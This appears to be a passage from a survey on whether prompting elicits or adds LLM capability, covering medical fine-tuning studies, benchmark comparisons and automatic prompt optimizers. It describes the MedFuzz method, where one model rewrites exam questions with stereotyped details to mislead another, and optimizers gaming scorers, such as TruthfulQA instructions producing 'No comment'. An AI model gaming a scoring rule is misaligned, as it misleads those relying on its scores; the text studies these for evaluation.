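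This is useful evidence for the elicitation reading. Changing a prompt's punctuation adds no medical information, so when a better format lets a base model catch up with its medical version, the base model must already have had the knowledge to do so. The three fixed demonstrations, like Medprompt's random ones, are unlikely to have supplied much of that knowledge. Jeong and colleagues plausibly suggest that medical training had little effect because common general training datasets often already include PubMed articles.

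A follow-up found a setting in which the extra training did help. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to ten medical language models. The follow-up comes from largely the same team, so it isn't an independent replication. The team also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions of each exam benchmark. The medical versions then won in 53.8% of cases and never lost, but their average advantage was only 1.6 points.

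The follow-up also used questions about real clinical notes, which are closer to what a hospital might want from a specialist model. With three demonstrations, the medical models won 8 comparisons, tied 5 and lost 17. Two of them did much better with no demonstrations, as Clinical-Camel won on seven of eight datasets and Med42-v1 on six, and neither lost on any. But their base model, Llama-2-70B, had not been trained to follow instructions, and Jeong and colleagues warn that it may often have failed to give a usable answer. Training a model to give usable answers would raise its score without adding medical knowledge.

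Newer work is more favourable to medical tuning. Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tested 77 models on difficult medical questions. The highest-scoring open models all had around 70 billion parameters and combined medical fine-tuning with training in long step-by-step reasoning. However, the ranking doesn't separate the effects of medical tuning and reasoning training as cleanly as a comparison of matched pairs would. OpenAI's o3, a generalist trained to reason, scored higher than any of the medical models.

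The claim that fine-tuning adds little is therefore well supported for further training on public medical text, in open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters tested with multiple-choice questions. Google instead trained Med-PaLM 2 mostly on exam questions with answers, so Jeong and colleagues' results can't show how much PaLM 2 gained from that training.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

In late 2023, Google and Microsoft had a similar dispute about two generalists. Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4. According to PromptHub, a company that sells prompt-management software, Google's launch comparison used different prompting methods for the two models. Microsoft responded on 12 December with *Steering at the Frontier* (2023), which reported GPT-4's results with an extended version of Medprompt.

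GPT-4 scored below Gemini Ultra on MMLU with the original Medprompt and above it only with the extended version, Medprompt+. DailyAI reported that the winning margin was 0.06 percentage points, or about eight of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions. The standard error of a 90% score on a test of that size is about 0.25 points.

Google had not yet released Gemini Ultra, so Microsoft could not run the extended Medprompt on it. Microsoft instead compared a GPT-4 system adjusted to MMLU with Google's published score. Gemini Ultra might have gained just as much from the same treatment. The comparison is weak evidence even that one system outscores the other, and almost no evidence of which model knew more.

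### Altered exam questions

Even a fair comparison on an exam may overstate what a system can do elsewhere, because exam questions follow conventions. In a medical licensing exam, for example, question writers include most details about a patient deliberately. A system can learn to exploit this, and a prompt full of solved exam questions may make it more likely to do so.

Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024), in *MedFuzz*, tested how well MedQA scores hold up when questions break the licensing exam's rules. The exam's guidelines forbid using a patient's background to tempt candidates into stereotyped reasoning, and the group had GPT-4 rewrite questions to do that. This attacker has the right answer and instructions to add patient details that draw the test-taker to a wrong option, while leaving the right answer obvious to a knowledgeable clinician. A second model, the target, then answers the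 new version. If the target is still correct, the attacker receives its reasoning and its confidence in each option, and tries again, up to five times.

One question describes a six-year-old boy with jaundice, anaemia, severe bone pain and abnormally curved blood cells. The target correctly chose sickle cell disease. The attacker then added that the family was poor and that the parents believed in herbal remedies and had immigrated from a region where another blood condition, HbC, is more common. It also added a family history of thalassemia, a third blood disorder. The target switched to HbC, even though the boy's symptoms and blood results had not changed.

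Ness and colleagues ran these attacks on seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four medical models, using 1,181 MedQA questions. Accuracy fell with each round, but by less each time. After five rounds, GPT-4 and Claude still roughly matched the average human score on the licensing exam, which they put at 76.6%. BioMistral, one of the medical models, was surprisingly robust to the attacks.

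Part of the fall would have happened even if the added details had no effect. The models answered with some randomness, and an attack counted as successful if the model gave even one wrong answer. A model that picks the right option 95% of the time, whatever the background details, would answer all five attempts correctly only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so nearly a quarter of the attacks on it would appear to work.

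To check for this problem, the group took a few successful attacks on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and wrote 30 control versions of the question that kept the sentence structure but replaced the loaded details with harmless ones. In the sickle cell case, none of the controls shifted the model's answers as much as the attack did. The other cases were less convincing, and the next best had a p-value of 0.1. The method therefore found at least one real weakness, but the overall drop in accuracy can't be read as the share of questions on which stereotypes lead a model to the wrong answer.

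MetaMedQA, one of the benchmarks Merenda and colleagues used, adds choices such as "none of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" to MedQA questions. It also includes some questions that are about fictional conditions or lack vital information. Merenda and colleagues used a version matched to a hard subset of MedQA, so scores on the two can be roughly compared.

| | Hard MedQA questions | MetaMedQA version |
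|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Random guessing | 23.0 | 18.7 |

The larger Llama model's score fell by 5.3 points, but the score expected from random guessing also fell by 4.3, since the altered questions have six options instead of four. Both models scored below chance even on the original questions, because the hard subset was limited to questions that fewer than half of the tested systems could answer, and such questions tend to have a tempting wrong option. Scores this low had little room to fall further, so the results are weak evidence of how the alterations would affect a model that does well on ordinary MedQA.

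Merenda and colleagues also tried several kinds of prompt on their questions, including instructions to reason step by step, three worked examples with explanations, and a simulated discussion among medical roles. These prompts had limited benefit, whereas Medprompt added an average of 7.1 points across ordinary medical datasets. Elaborate prompts may therefore help mostly with ordinary exam questions, although Merenda and colleagues tested different models and did not use Medprompt.

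A direct test would compare Medprompt with a plain prompt on the same questions before and after they were altered, to see whether Medprompt's gain remained. Neither Ness and colleagues nor Merenda and colleagues did this. Ness and colleagues gave the models they tested demonstrations and asked for reasoning, much as Medprompt does, but had no plain prompt for comparison. The nearest evidence comes from the 2024 Japanese licensing exam, where Medprompt still raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 5.4 points. Those questions were new to the model but otherwise ordinary, so a prompt that mainly helped it follow exam conventions would have raised its score too.

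## How automatic prompt optimizers find their prompts

Nori and colleagues built Medprompt by hand, through trial and error. A prompt optimizer automates that process by proposing prompts, scoring them on examples and keeping the best. The prompts are usually proposed by a language model, called the meta-model, which may be the model under test or a different one.

Automation helps because people are bad at predicting which wording will work. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. Both ask Llama-3.3-70B to solve an elementary problem in several steps and put the final answer between the same two markers. The model scored 37.6% with one and 53.8% with the other.

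### The problem and the budget

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, state the problem as follows. The weights are fixed, so the optimizer can choose only the instruction, ρ. For a question Q with the correct answer A, the score f(ρ, Q, A) is 1 if the model answers A after receiving ρ and Q, and 0 if it doesn't. The best instruction has the highest expected score:

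ρ* = arg max_ρ E[f(ρ, Q, A)]

The expectation covers all questions of the relevant kind, including ones nobody has written yet, so the optimizer has to estimate it from a limited set of labelled examples. Each rollout, meaning one scored run of the tested system on one example, also takes compute. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the goal as finding the best prompt with at most B rollouts.

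With 2,000 rollouts, an optimizer could try 20 prompts on 100 examples each, or 100 prompts on 20 examples each. A set of 100 prompts is more likely to include an excellent one. But luck affects a score on 20 examples more than twice as much as a score on 100, so the optimizer is also more likely to pick a prompt that isn't the best.

When developers train a model, they calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score. They can't do this with the words of a prompt, which don't change by tiny amounts, and a company that sells access to a model may not reveal the internal numbers the calculation needs. Prompt optimizers instead use a meta-model to suggest prompts, and they differ mainly in the information they give it. That information matters for the elicitation and engineering readings because any of it can end up in the prompt.

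APE, OPRO, DSPy and MIPRO, the first four optimizers below, date from 2022 to 2024. Their scores come from models that newer ones have replaced, but current optimizers still use their methods.

### APE: inferring the instruction from examples

Zhou and colleagues' Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE, works backwards from solved examples to an instruction.

1. Show the meta-model a few questions with their answers, and ask what instruction would have produced those answers.
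2. Sample about 50 candidate instructions.
3. Run the tested model with each candidate on a small subset of the labelled examples, and record how many it gets right.
4. Drop the low scorers and test the others on further examples until only a few remain, then score those on the whole training set.
5. Return the instruction with the highest score.

APE produces a single instruction, normally without examples. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 24 simple language tasks, such as making a noun plural, using OpenAI's InstructGPT. APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 0.810 for APE's instructions and 0.749 for the human-written ones. On 21 harder tasks selected from the BIG-Bench collection, APE matched or beat the standard human prompt on 17.

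Testing several candidates was important, since an earlier method that used the meta-model's suggestion without testing alternatives did worse on all 24 tasks. Repeating the search was much less useful. In an optional extra stage, the meta-model writes variations on the best instructions and the program scores them. This hardly changed the top score, so Zhou and colleagues left the stage off by default.

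These results support the view that prompts elicit capability the model already had, since an instruction to write the plural of a noun contains no plurals. The labelled examples only helped to identify the task, much as Reynolds and McDonell had argued that demonstrations do.

On maths, APE improved on a human-written prompt, "Let's think step by step", which had raised InstructGPT's GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7%. Zhou and colleagues collected reasoning that this prompt had produced, removed the cases with wrong answers, and searched for an opening that made the remaining reasoning more likely. The best opening began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and added a clause about getting the right answer. It scored 43.0%, a gain of 2.3 points on top of the 30.3 from the human-written prompt.

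An optimizer will also exploit weaknesses in the scoring rule. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, some of APE's instructions earned very high truthfulness scores by getting the model to give answers such as "No comment". Zhou and colleagues warn that their TruthfulQA results are not comparable with results on the original benchmark, which tests models without examples, because APE used 100 of the 817 questions to find its instructions. The instructions were generic and contained none of those questions, but APE needed labelled data to choose them.

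### OPRO: showing the meta-model earlier scores

APE doesn't give its meta-model feedback on how well its suggestions performed. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that does, called Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO).

1. Score one or more starting instructions on a sample of the training questions. For GSM8K the sample was 3.5% of the training set, or about 260 questions.
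2. Write a message to the meta-model that lists the best 20 instructions so far with their scores, from lowest to highest. Add three solved training examples and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible.
3. Send this message eight times to get eight new instructions.
4. Score them on the same sample and add them to the list.
5. Repeat for up to 200 steps, and keep the best instruction.

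The best-known result came from a version of Google's PaLM 2-L that had not been trained to follow instructions. The instruction appeared at the start of the model's answer, and the model continued from there.

| Opening of the answer | Origin | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | OPRO | 80.2 |
| "Break this down." | OPRO, with another meta-model | 79.9 |
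| "Let's think step by step." | Written by people | 71.8 |
| "Let's solve the problem." | OPRO's starting point | 60.8 |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way …" | APE | 58.8 |
| None | | 34.0 |

The OPRO scores are slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues report whichever instruction did best on the test questions for each pair of models. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 1.1 points, so this selection can't explain the deep-breath prompt's 8.4-point lead over "Let's think step by step". The deep-breath prompt also beat that phrase on two other maths benchmarks, by 9.6 points on MultiArith and 9.4 on AQuA.

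None of these openings contains any mathematics, yet PaLM 2-L scored more than twice as high with the best one as with none. That is strong evidence that the baseline understated what the model could do. The gain was much smaller for text-bison, a related Google model that had been trained to follow instructions. It scored 56.8% with no instruction, 64.4% with "Let's think step by step" and 68.5% with the best OPRO prompt.

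A prompt's wording can evidently have large effects that have little to do with its meaning, so we can't conclude that the model responded to the idea of taking a deep breath. PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", but only 49.4% with a sentence that combined the two. These effects can also fail to carry over to other models. APE's maths prompt beat "Let's think step by step" on InstructGPT but trailed it by 13 points on PaLM 2-L.

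The meta-model found better instructions when it was shown how earlier ones had scored. When it had to write 50 instructions at once, without feedback, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test set. With feedback, OPRO found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%, within about six steps of eight instructions each. It didn't find the deep-breath prompt until step 107. At about 260 questions per instruction, reaching that step took more than 200,000 rollouts if every suggestion was new.

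The method also needs a capable model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reports that it worked for Gemini-Pro, scoring 76.9% on GSM8K compared with 71.3% for "Let's think step by step". On three of the four smaller open models in the study, OPRO did worse than a prompt with two worked examples. Its best instruction for LLaMa-2-70b, "The correlation is present", scored 28.0%, compared with 48.7% for the worked examples.

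### DSPy: collecting demonstrations from successful runs

APE and OPRO tune one instruction for one call to a model, but many systems make several calls. To answer a question about two people, for example, a program might have the model write a search query, retrieve passages from Wikipedia, write a second query and then compose an answer. A dataset usually includes the correct final answer but not the correct search queries, so the intermediate steps can't be scored directly.

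*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework in which a developer declares each step in a line such as "question -> answer" and a compiler fills in the prompts. Only the final answer is scored.

1. Run the program on training questions and record the input and output of every step.
2. Keep the runs whose final answer passes the scoring rule, and discard the others.
3. Store each step of a successful run as a possible demonstration for that step.
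4. Draw random sets of these demonstrations, put each set into the program's prompts, and score the results on validation questions.
5. Keep the best set. If the original program was weak, use the improved one to collect better demonstrations and repeat.

The prompt ends up containing demonstrations the model wrote itself, kept only if their answers match the answer key, as in Medprompt. Khattab and colleagues found, as Nori and colleagues did, that the model's own reasoning could replace human explanations. On the GSM8K test set, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% with demonstrations it had generated and 72.4% with demonstrations containing human reasoning.

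The paper's main claim is that DSPy can raise GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 33% to 82%. The scores on the development questions show that most of that rise did not come from finding better demonstrations.

| Program, with GPT-3.5 | Accuracy on development questions |
|---|---|
| Answers directly, eight random demonstrations | 33.1 |
| Reasons first, eight random demonstrations | 63.0 |
| Reasons first, demonstrations from successful runs | 80.3 |
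| The same, with an ensemble | 88.3 |

The developer's decision to have the model reason before answering added 30 points, the search for demonstrations added about 17, and the ensemble added 8. The headline's 82% is the last program's test score of 81.6%, rounded, while the 33% is a development score. The search could also introduce reasoning, as well as better examples. When Khattab and colleagues applied it to the program that answers directly, it found prompts that let the model reason in the space for the answer, and after two rounds the test score rose from 25.2% to 61.7%.

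On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, a program that searched twice scored 31.2% on the test set with random demonstrations and 39.6% with demonstrations from successful runs. Part of a correct answer may come from the retrieved passages. The new demonstrations improved how the model used an outside source, so the final score is a poor measure of the facts in its weights.

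### MIPRO: choosing instructions and demonstrations together

The first version of DSPy focused on demonstrations. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) extended the search to instructions with an optimizer called MIPRO. Its successor in the DSPy library is MIPROv2.

1. Collect several sets of demonstrations for each step of the program from successful runs, as DSPy does.
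2. Give the meta-model a summary of the dataset, a summary of the program and some of the successful runs, and have it write several instructions for each step.
3. Choose one instruction and one set of demonstrations for every step, and score the whole program on a small batch of training examples.
4. Use the score to update a statistical model of which choices tend to go with good results, and let that model suggest the next combination.
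5. At intervals, run the combination with the best average so far on the full training set. Return the best one tested this way.

MIPRO uses a statistical model because the number of combinations grows quickly. A program with two steps, each with ten possible instructions and ten possible sets of demonstrations, has 10,000 possible versions. The model, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, in effect favours choices that have been more common in high-scoring trials than in low-scoring ones. This lets it learn from earlier trials, even from noisy scores on small batches.

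Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven programs with Llama3-8B. It beat the other optimizers on five, by as much as 13% in accuracy. Good demonstrations were often essential to the largest gains, but instructions became more important when a task had conditional rules, such as giving a different kind of answer in a special case. A few examples may not include the special case, but an instruction can describe it.

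Opsahl-Ong and colleagues point out that the scores help this kind of search choose among existing instructions but don't help the meta-model write better ones. If none of the existing instructions mentions an important rule, every combination the search tries will also lack it.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts after reading failures

GEPA (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, lets the meta-model read a full record of a run. The record might show that the model searched for the right person but the wrong year, or that its code failed with a particular error message, while a score of 0 shows only that the run failed.

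1. Divide the training data into a feedback set and a validation set. Score the starting program on every validation example.
2. Pick a program from the pool of candidates, and pick one of its prompts to revise.
3. Run the program on a few feedback examples. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the score and any written comments from the scorer.
4. Give the meta-model the current prompt with these records, and have it work out what caused the failures and write a new prompt.
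5. Run the new version on the same few examples. If the score doesn't improve, discard it. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
6. When the rollouts run out, return the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how it chooses a prompt to revise in step 2. Suppose three prompts are tested on four questions. Prompt A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right, B gets 1 and 2, and C gets only 4. A search that always revised the best prompt would revise A every time. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every question, but keeps C, the only prompt that gets question 4 right. Each remaining prompt's chance of being picked is proportional to the number of questions on which it has the top score, so GEPA picks A three times out of four and C once.

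Agrawal and colleagues found that this rule roughly doubled GEPA's gains on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. GEPA improved on the starting prompts by 12.4 points with the rule, and by 6.1 points when it revised only the best candidate. Apparently, a prompt that does poorly overall can still be worth revising if it handles one unusual kind of question well.

GEPA usually produces long written instructions and no demonstrations. For one step of a HotpotQA program, the starting prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query". GEPA turned it into about a page of advice on how to search for whatever the first search had missed. Its prompts can also include material specific to the benchmark. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found scoring criteria copied from the feedback, and *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found lessons about individual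 training tasks. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a DeepSeek model gained 5.6 points on a maths benchmark largely through rules about the form of the answer.

### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO has a model attempt the same question several times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better-than-average attempts more likely. GEPA, GRPO, and MIPROv2 all started from Qwen3-8B and the same six systems.

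| Benchmark | Task | Baseline | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | Checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
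| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search for documents. On the other four benchmarks, GEPA's average lead is about 0.7 points. One of these is AIME, where GRPO leads by 6 points, or about two problems on a 30-problem exam.

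Agrawal and colleagues also say that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO ran for 24,000. But no one can tell during a search whether a better prompt is still to come, and the full IFBench search took 3,593 rollouts. Over all six benchmarks, GEPA's searches averaged 3,936 rollouts, which is still about six times fewer than GRPO used.

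This comparison may understate what GRPO can do. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so 24,000 is a fairly short training run. They also used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, though they report a similar result when they trained all the weights. On HotpotQA, GRPO gained one point while MIPROv2 gained 13 without changing any weights, which suggests that this GRPO run was a weak baseline on that task. GRPO also learns only from the score, whereas GEPA could use the written feedback as well. The experiment shows that GEPA makes better use of a few thousand rollouts, but not how the two would compare after long training.

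A comparison of prompt optimizers alone gave a similar result on GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights OpenAI does not release. GEPA raised the model's average from 53.0% to 65.2%, a gain more than double MIPROv2's 5.6 points. The prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points. These prompts probably contained useful information about the tasks, since quirks of wording that suit one model, like those OPRO found, would be less likely to help a model from another company.

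This makes the gains harder to classify than those from the deep-breath prompt. Qwen3-8B served as its own meta-model, so the advice didn't come from a stronger model. But it wrote that advice after reading feedback from an external scorer that had the answers, and under the starting prompt it had not shown the behaviour the advice described.

GEPA spends most of its rollouts choosing among prompts rather than learning from failures. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, it needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training examples to reach its best prompts, and it used the rest for validation. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tested variants of GEPA that make 20 full passes over the validation set instead of 30. One of the variants did best on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, although testing several variants gives them more chances to win than a single competing method has.

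### An audit that keeps only generating and selecting

Choosing prompts may produce most of the gain, since it uses so much of the budget. Chen (2026) tested this in *Simplicity Goes Far* by returning to APE's recipe with newer models. The simplified method, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), has four steps.

1. Draw a few solved examples at random from the training set.
2. Show them to the meta-model and have it write a prompt for the system.
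3. Score the prompt on a fixed sample of 15 to 50 validation examples.
4. Keep the prompt if it beats the best one so far, then start again with new examples.

The meta-model's input never includes earlier prompts, scores or records of failures, so it writes each prompt from scratch, without reflection or evolution. Chen ran this method and GEPA on the same six benchmarks, using GPT-4.1-mini both to write the prompts and to do the tasks.

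| Benchmark | Baseline | GEPA | DCPS | GEPA rollouts | DCPS rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

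DCPS and GEPA both averaged 61.14%, and DCPS used less than half as many rollouts. MIPROv2 scored 56.9% with GEPA's budget. Chen's GEPA run gained 10.9 points over the baseline, fairly close to the 12.2 that Agrawal and colleagues had reported, so the tie is not due to an unusually poor GEPA result.

But the tie depends on one benchmark, HoVer, where the two methods used about the same number of rollouts. DCPS scored only 45.7% there with 620 rollouts, and Chen's main results use a longer run of 7,068. With the shorter run, its average over the six benchmarks would have been 59.6%. On the other five, DCPS averaged 62.4% with 700 rollouts, and GEPA averaged 63.4% with about 3,300. Coming within a point of GEPA with roughly a fifth of the rollouts is arguably more impressive than the tie.

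GEPA kept a lead on some tasks that require longer reasoning, including 6 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math. Extending the DCPS search on HotpotQA to 6,120 rollouts reduced the gap to 1.3 points, so GEPA's larger budget can explain most of its lead there. More searching did not help on LiveBench-Math, where validation scores rose while test scores fell. With Qwen3-8B, the overall averages were again close, at 62.5% for GEPA and 62.1% for DCPS, but GEPA led on HotpotQA, LiveBench-Math and AIME.

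Each result comes from a single run with one random seed, and Chen doesn't present them as a reliable ranking. A second run could reverse a difference of a few points on one benchmark. The results also don't show which part of GEPA produced its lead on reasoning tasks, because DCPS removes reflection, evolution and merging all at once.

The validation scores predicted the test scores poorly. On IFBench, the winning DCPS prompt scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test. Chen attributes such gaps partly to the winner's curse, in which the top-scoring prompt is usually one that got lucky. The IFBench budget was enough to score 20 prompts on 30 examples each. If every prompt had a true accuracy of 51.5%, the luckiest of the 20 would score about 17 points too high on average. The actual gap was 45 points, so the validation examples were probably also much easier than the test questions.

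In a second experiment, Chen froze the meta-model of StablePrompt, an optimizer that normally trains it by reinforcement learning, and kept the rest of the method the same. With a small Google model under test and scores averaged over three seeds, freezing the meta-model made no real difference on text classification (77.1% frozen, 76.7% trained). The trained version scored 1.8 points higher on MMLU and 2.3 points higher on a set of tasks where the model has to write its answer. On simple tasks like those in the APE paper, it led by 4.4 points after 30 passes through the data, but the frozen version caught up when Chen ran it for 100.

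The audit also puts a limit on how much information the labelled data could have added to the prompts. DCPS tried about 20 prompts each on HotpotQA, IFBench and AIME. The validation answers could affect only which of the 20 was chosen, and that choice carries at most 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20). The only other labelled data was the few solved examples that GPT-4.1-mini saw before writing each prompt. These could have shown it what kind of output scored well, and in principle it could have copied facts from them. Everything else in the prompt came from GPT-4.1-mini's own weights. This supports the elicitation reading of DCPS's gains, at least where the retrieved documents did not supply the answers. It doesn't show whether GEPA's extra points on LiveBench-Math came from elicitation, because GEPA's meta-model read detailed feedback on failed runs and could write what it learned into the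 prompt.

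## What optimized prompts contain, and how to divide a gain among the parts

The simplest way to judge a gain is to read the winning prompt, which is usually available, and identify what it gives the model that the baseline prompt did not. Most of the content falls into seven kinds, shown here with invented or generic examples.

| Kind of content | Example | Reading a gain would favour |
|---|---|---|
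| Cue to reason | "Let's think step by step" | Elicitation |
| Output format | "Put the final answer on its own line" | Elicitation |
| General strategy | "Look for the fact that links the two documents" | Usually elicitation |
| Demonstrations | A chess position with its best move | Either, depending on what the example supplies |
| Domain facts or rules | The maximum daily dose of a drug | Engineering |
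| The scorer's criteria | "A summary without these two headings scores zero" | Engineering |
| Answers | "The answer to question 12 is B" | Engineering |

A cue to reason or a line about format contains no information about the test's subject, so the knowledge behind any new correct answers must come from the model. The same is usually true of a strategy, although a prompt that explains how to solve one type of equation could supply a method the model lacked. Scoring criteria are harder to classify. If the baseline prompt left out a requirement that any examiner would announce, adding it only clarifies the task. But criteria can also raise a score without making the answers better by any other standard.

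Optimized prompts tend to mix these kinds. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) includes a HotpotQA prompt that adds a strategy to a plain baseline, which is to work out what each document contributes and follow the chain to the end. The prompt also requires the shortest phrase that fully answers the question, and people's full names as they appear in the document, including middle names. A human reader would accept a name with or without the middle name, but a scorer that requires an exact match with the answer key would not, so the naming rule is partly about format and partly about the scorer. The rule contains no facts about anyone, so a gain from it would mean the model had been finding the right person but losing the point over the wording.

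### Missing facts and leaked answers

A prompt can also supply information missing from the question. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, used maths problems with necessary information removed. An invented example is "Ana buys some pens at $2 each. How much does she pay?" GPT-4.1-mini scored 1.1% on these problems, mostly because it declined to answer 94.6% of them, which was the sensible response. GEPA's optimized prompt cut the refusals to 15.8%, but the score rose only to 1.2%, because a general instruction can't supply the information missing from each problem.

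The group then showed GPT-4.1-mini the reference answer to each question and had it rewrite the question, using guidelines on which details a good question should include. This simulates a user who knows the missing facts. When the same model answered the rewritten questions separately, without the reference answers, it scored 90.6%, close to the 96.4% it scored on the complete originals. Nearly all of that gain depends on outside information, which fits the engineering reading. But the model still did the arithmetic itself, and the 1.1% score had not measured that ability.

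A writer that has seen the answer can simply give it away, so the group needed a way to tell a missing fact from a leaked solution. They broke the prompt, the reference answer and the original question into overlapping strings of six characters and calculated

λ = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

Here P, A and Q are the sets of strings from the prompt, the answer and the question. λ is the share of the answer's strings, excluding those also in the question, that appear in the prompt. During the search for guidelines, the program rejected a rewritten question if its λ exceeded a limit, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.45 depending on the task.

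This catches long copied passages but misses paraphrases and short final answers at the end of long reasoning. If the reference solution for Ana's pens runs to several lines and ends in 12, a prompt that gives away only the 12 has a very low λ. The program therefore also rejected prompts with phrases such as "The final answer is 42." Richter and colleagues found no leaked answers when they inspected the guidelines by hand, though they acknowledge that their detectors can miss leaks.

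### Chess prompts made mostly of examples

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues measured how much of each kind of content optimizers put into prompts. They ran six optimizers on eight models, with 559 chess puzzles for training and 559 for testing. Every search started from the same 55-character instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The model also received the position as text and a list of legal moves.

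They took the prompts from the best optimizer for each model and sorted the text into four categories: examples, chess guidance, formatting, and persona (a role for the model to play). A language model labelled the instructions sentence by sentence, so the proportions are approximate.

The largest gain, 7.6 points, came on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from some of the shortest prompts. The optimizer that wrote them, SIMBA, compares successful runs with failed ones and adds rules or solved examples. Over three runs, these prompts averaged 930 characters, about 78% examples and 22% chess advice, with no additional formatting instructions. Another optimizer, GEPA, did best on four other models. Its prompts for them averaged between 2,109 and 3,626 characters and contained more chess advice, as well as formatting instructions and a persona.

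Lesort and colleagues print one of the three Flash Lite prompts in full. It is 901 characters long and consists of the starting instruction and three solved positions. Each position comes with its legal moves and the move to play, but no explanation of why that move is good. Three unexplained moves can hardly teach the tactics needed for 559 other puzzles, so these examples probably brought out chess ability that Flash Lite already had, much as Medprompt's random demonstrations seem to have done for medicine.

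The examples might instead have helped by showing the right output format. With the starting prompt, 4.9% of Flash Lite's moves were illegal or unreadable, so there was some room for this. But the three examples don't use the same notation. Two give the starting and ending squares, and the third gives the piece and its destination. In short games against the chess engine Stockfish, Flash Lite's illegal attempts rose from 5 of 278 with the starting prompt to 10 of 267 with its best optimized prompt. Those counts are small, but they are no evidence that the prompt fixed a formatting problem.

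Five of the seven other models did worse with Flash Lite's best prompt than with the plain instruction. Useful chess knowledge should have helped at least the weaker models, unless they couldn't use it. It seems more likely that the examples suited something particular to Flash Lite.

Results from other optimizers give a rough idea of which part mattered. An optimizer that only adds demonstrations raised Flash Lite's score by 6.9 points, nearly as much as SIMBA did. One that only rewrites the instruction raised it by 2.8 points on average, with large differences between runs. These gains are consistent with the proportions of demonstrations and instructions in SIMBA's prompts, but the length of a passage is often a poor guide to its effect.

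### One section out of eight

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, studied optimizers in which a language model criticizes the tested model's answers and then revises the prompt. One of their best prompts, for a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth called Web of Lies, had eight sections and more than 75 lines. They tested the prompt with each section removed in turn, and then each section alone. They ran every version five times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that only one section had a clear effect.

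That section included a rule that the model should never accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles always have definite answers. This is false, but "unknown" is only rarely correct, and Claude gave it far too often. The rule came from a mistake by the model acting as critic, which had required definite answers to a puzzle that had none for one of the characters.

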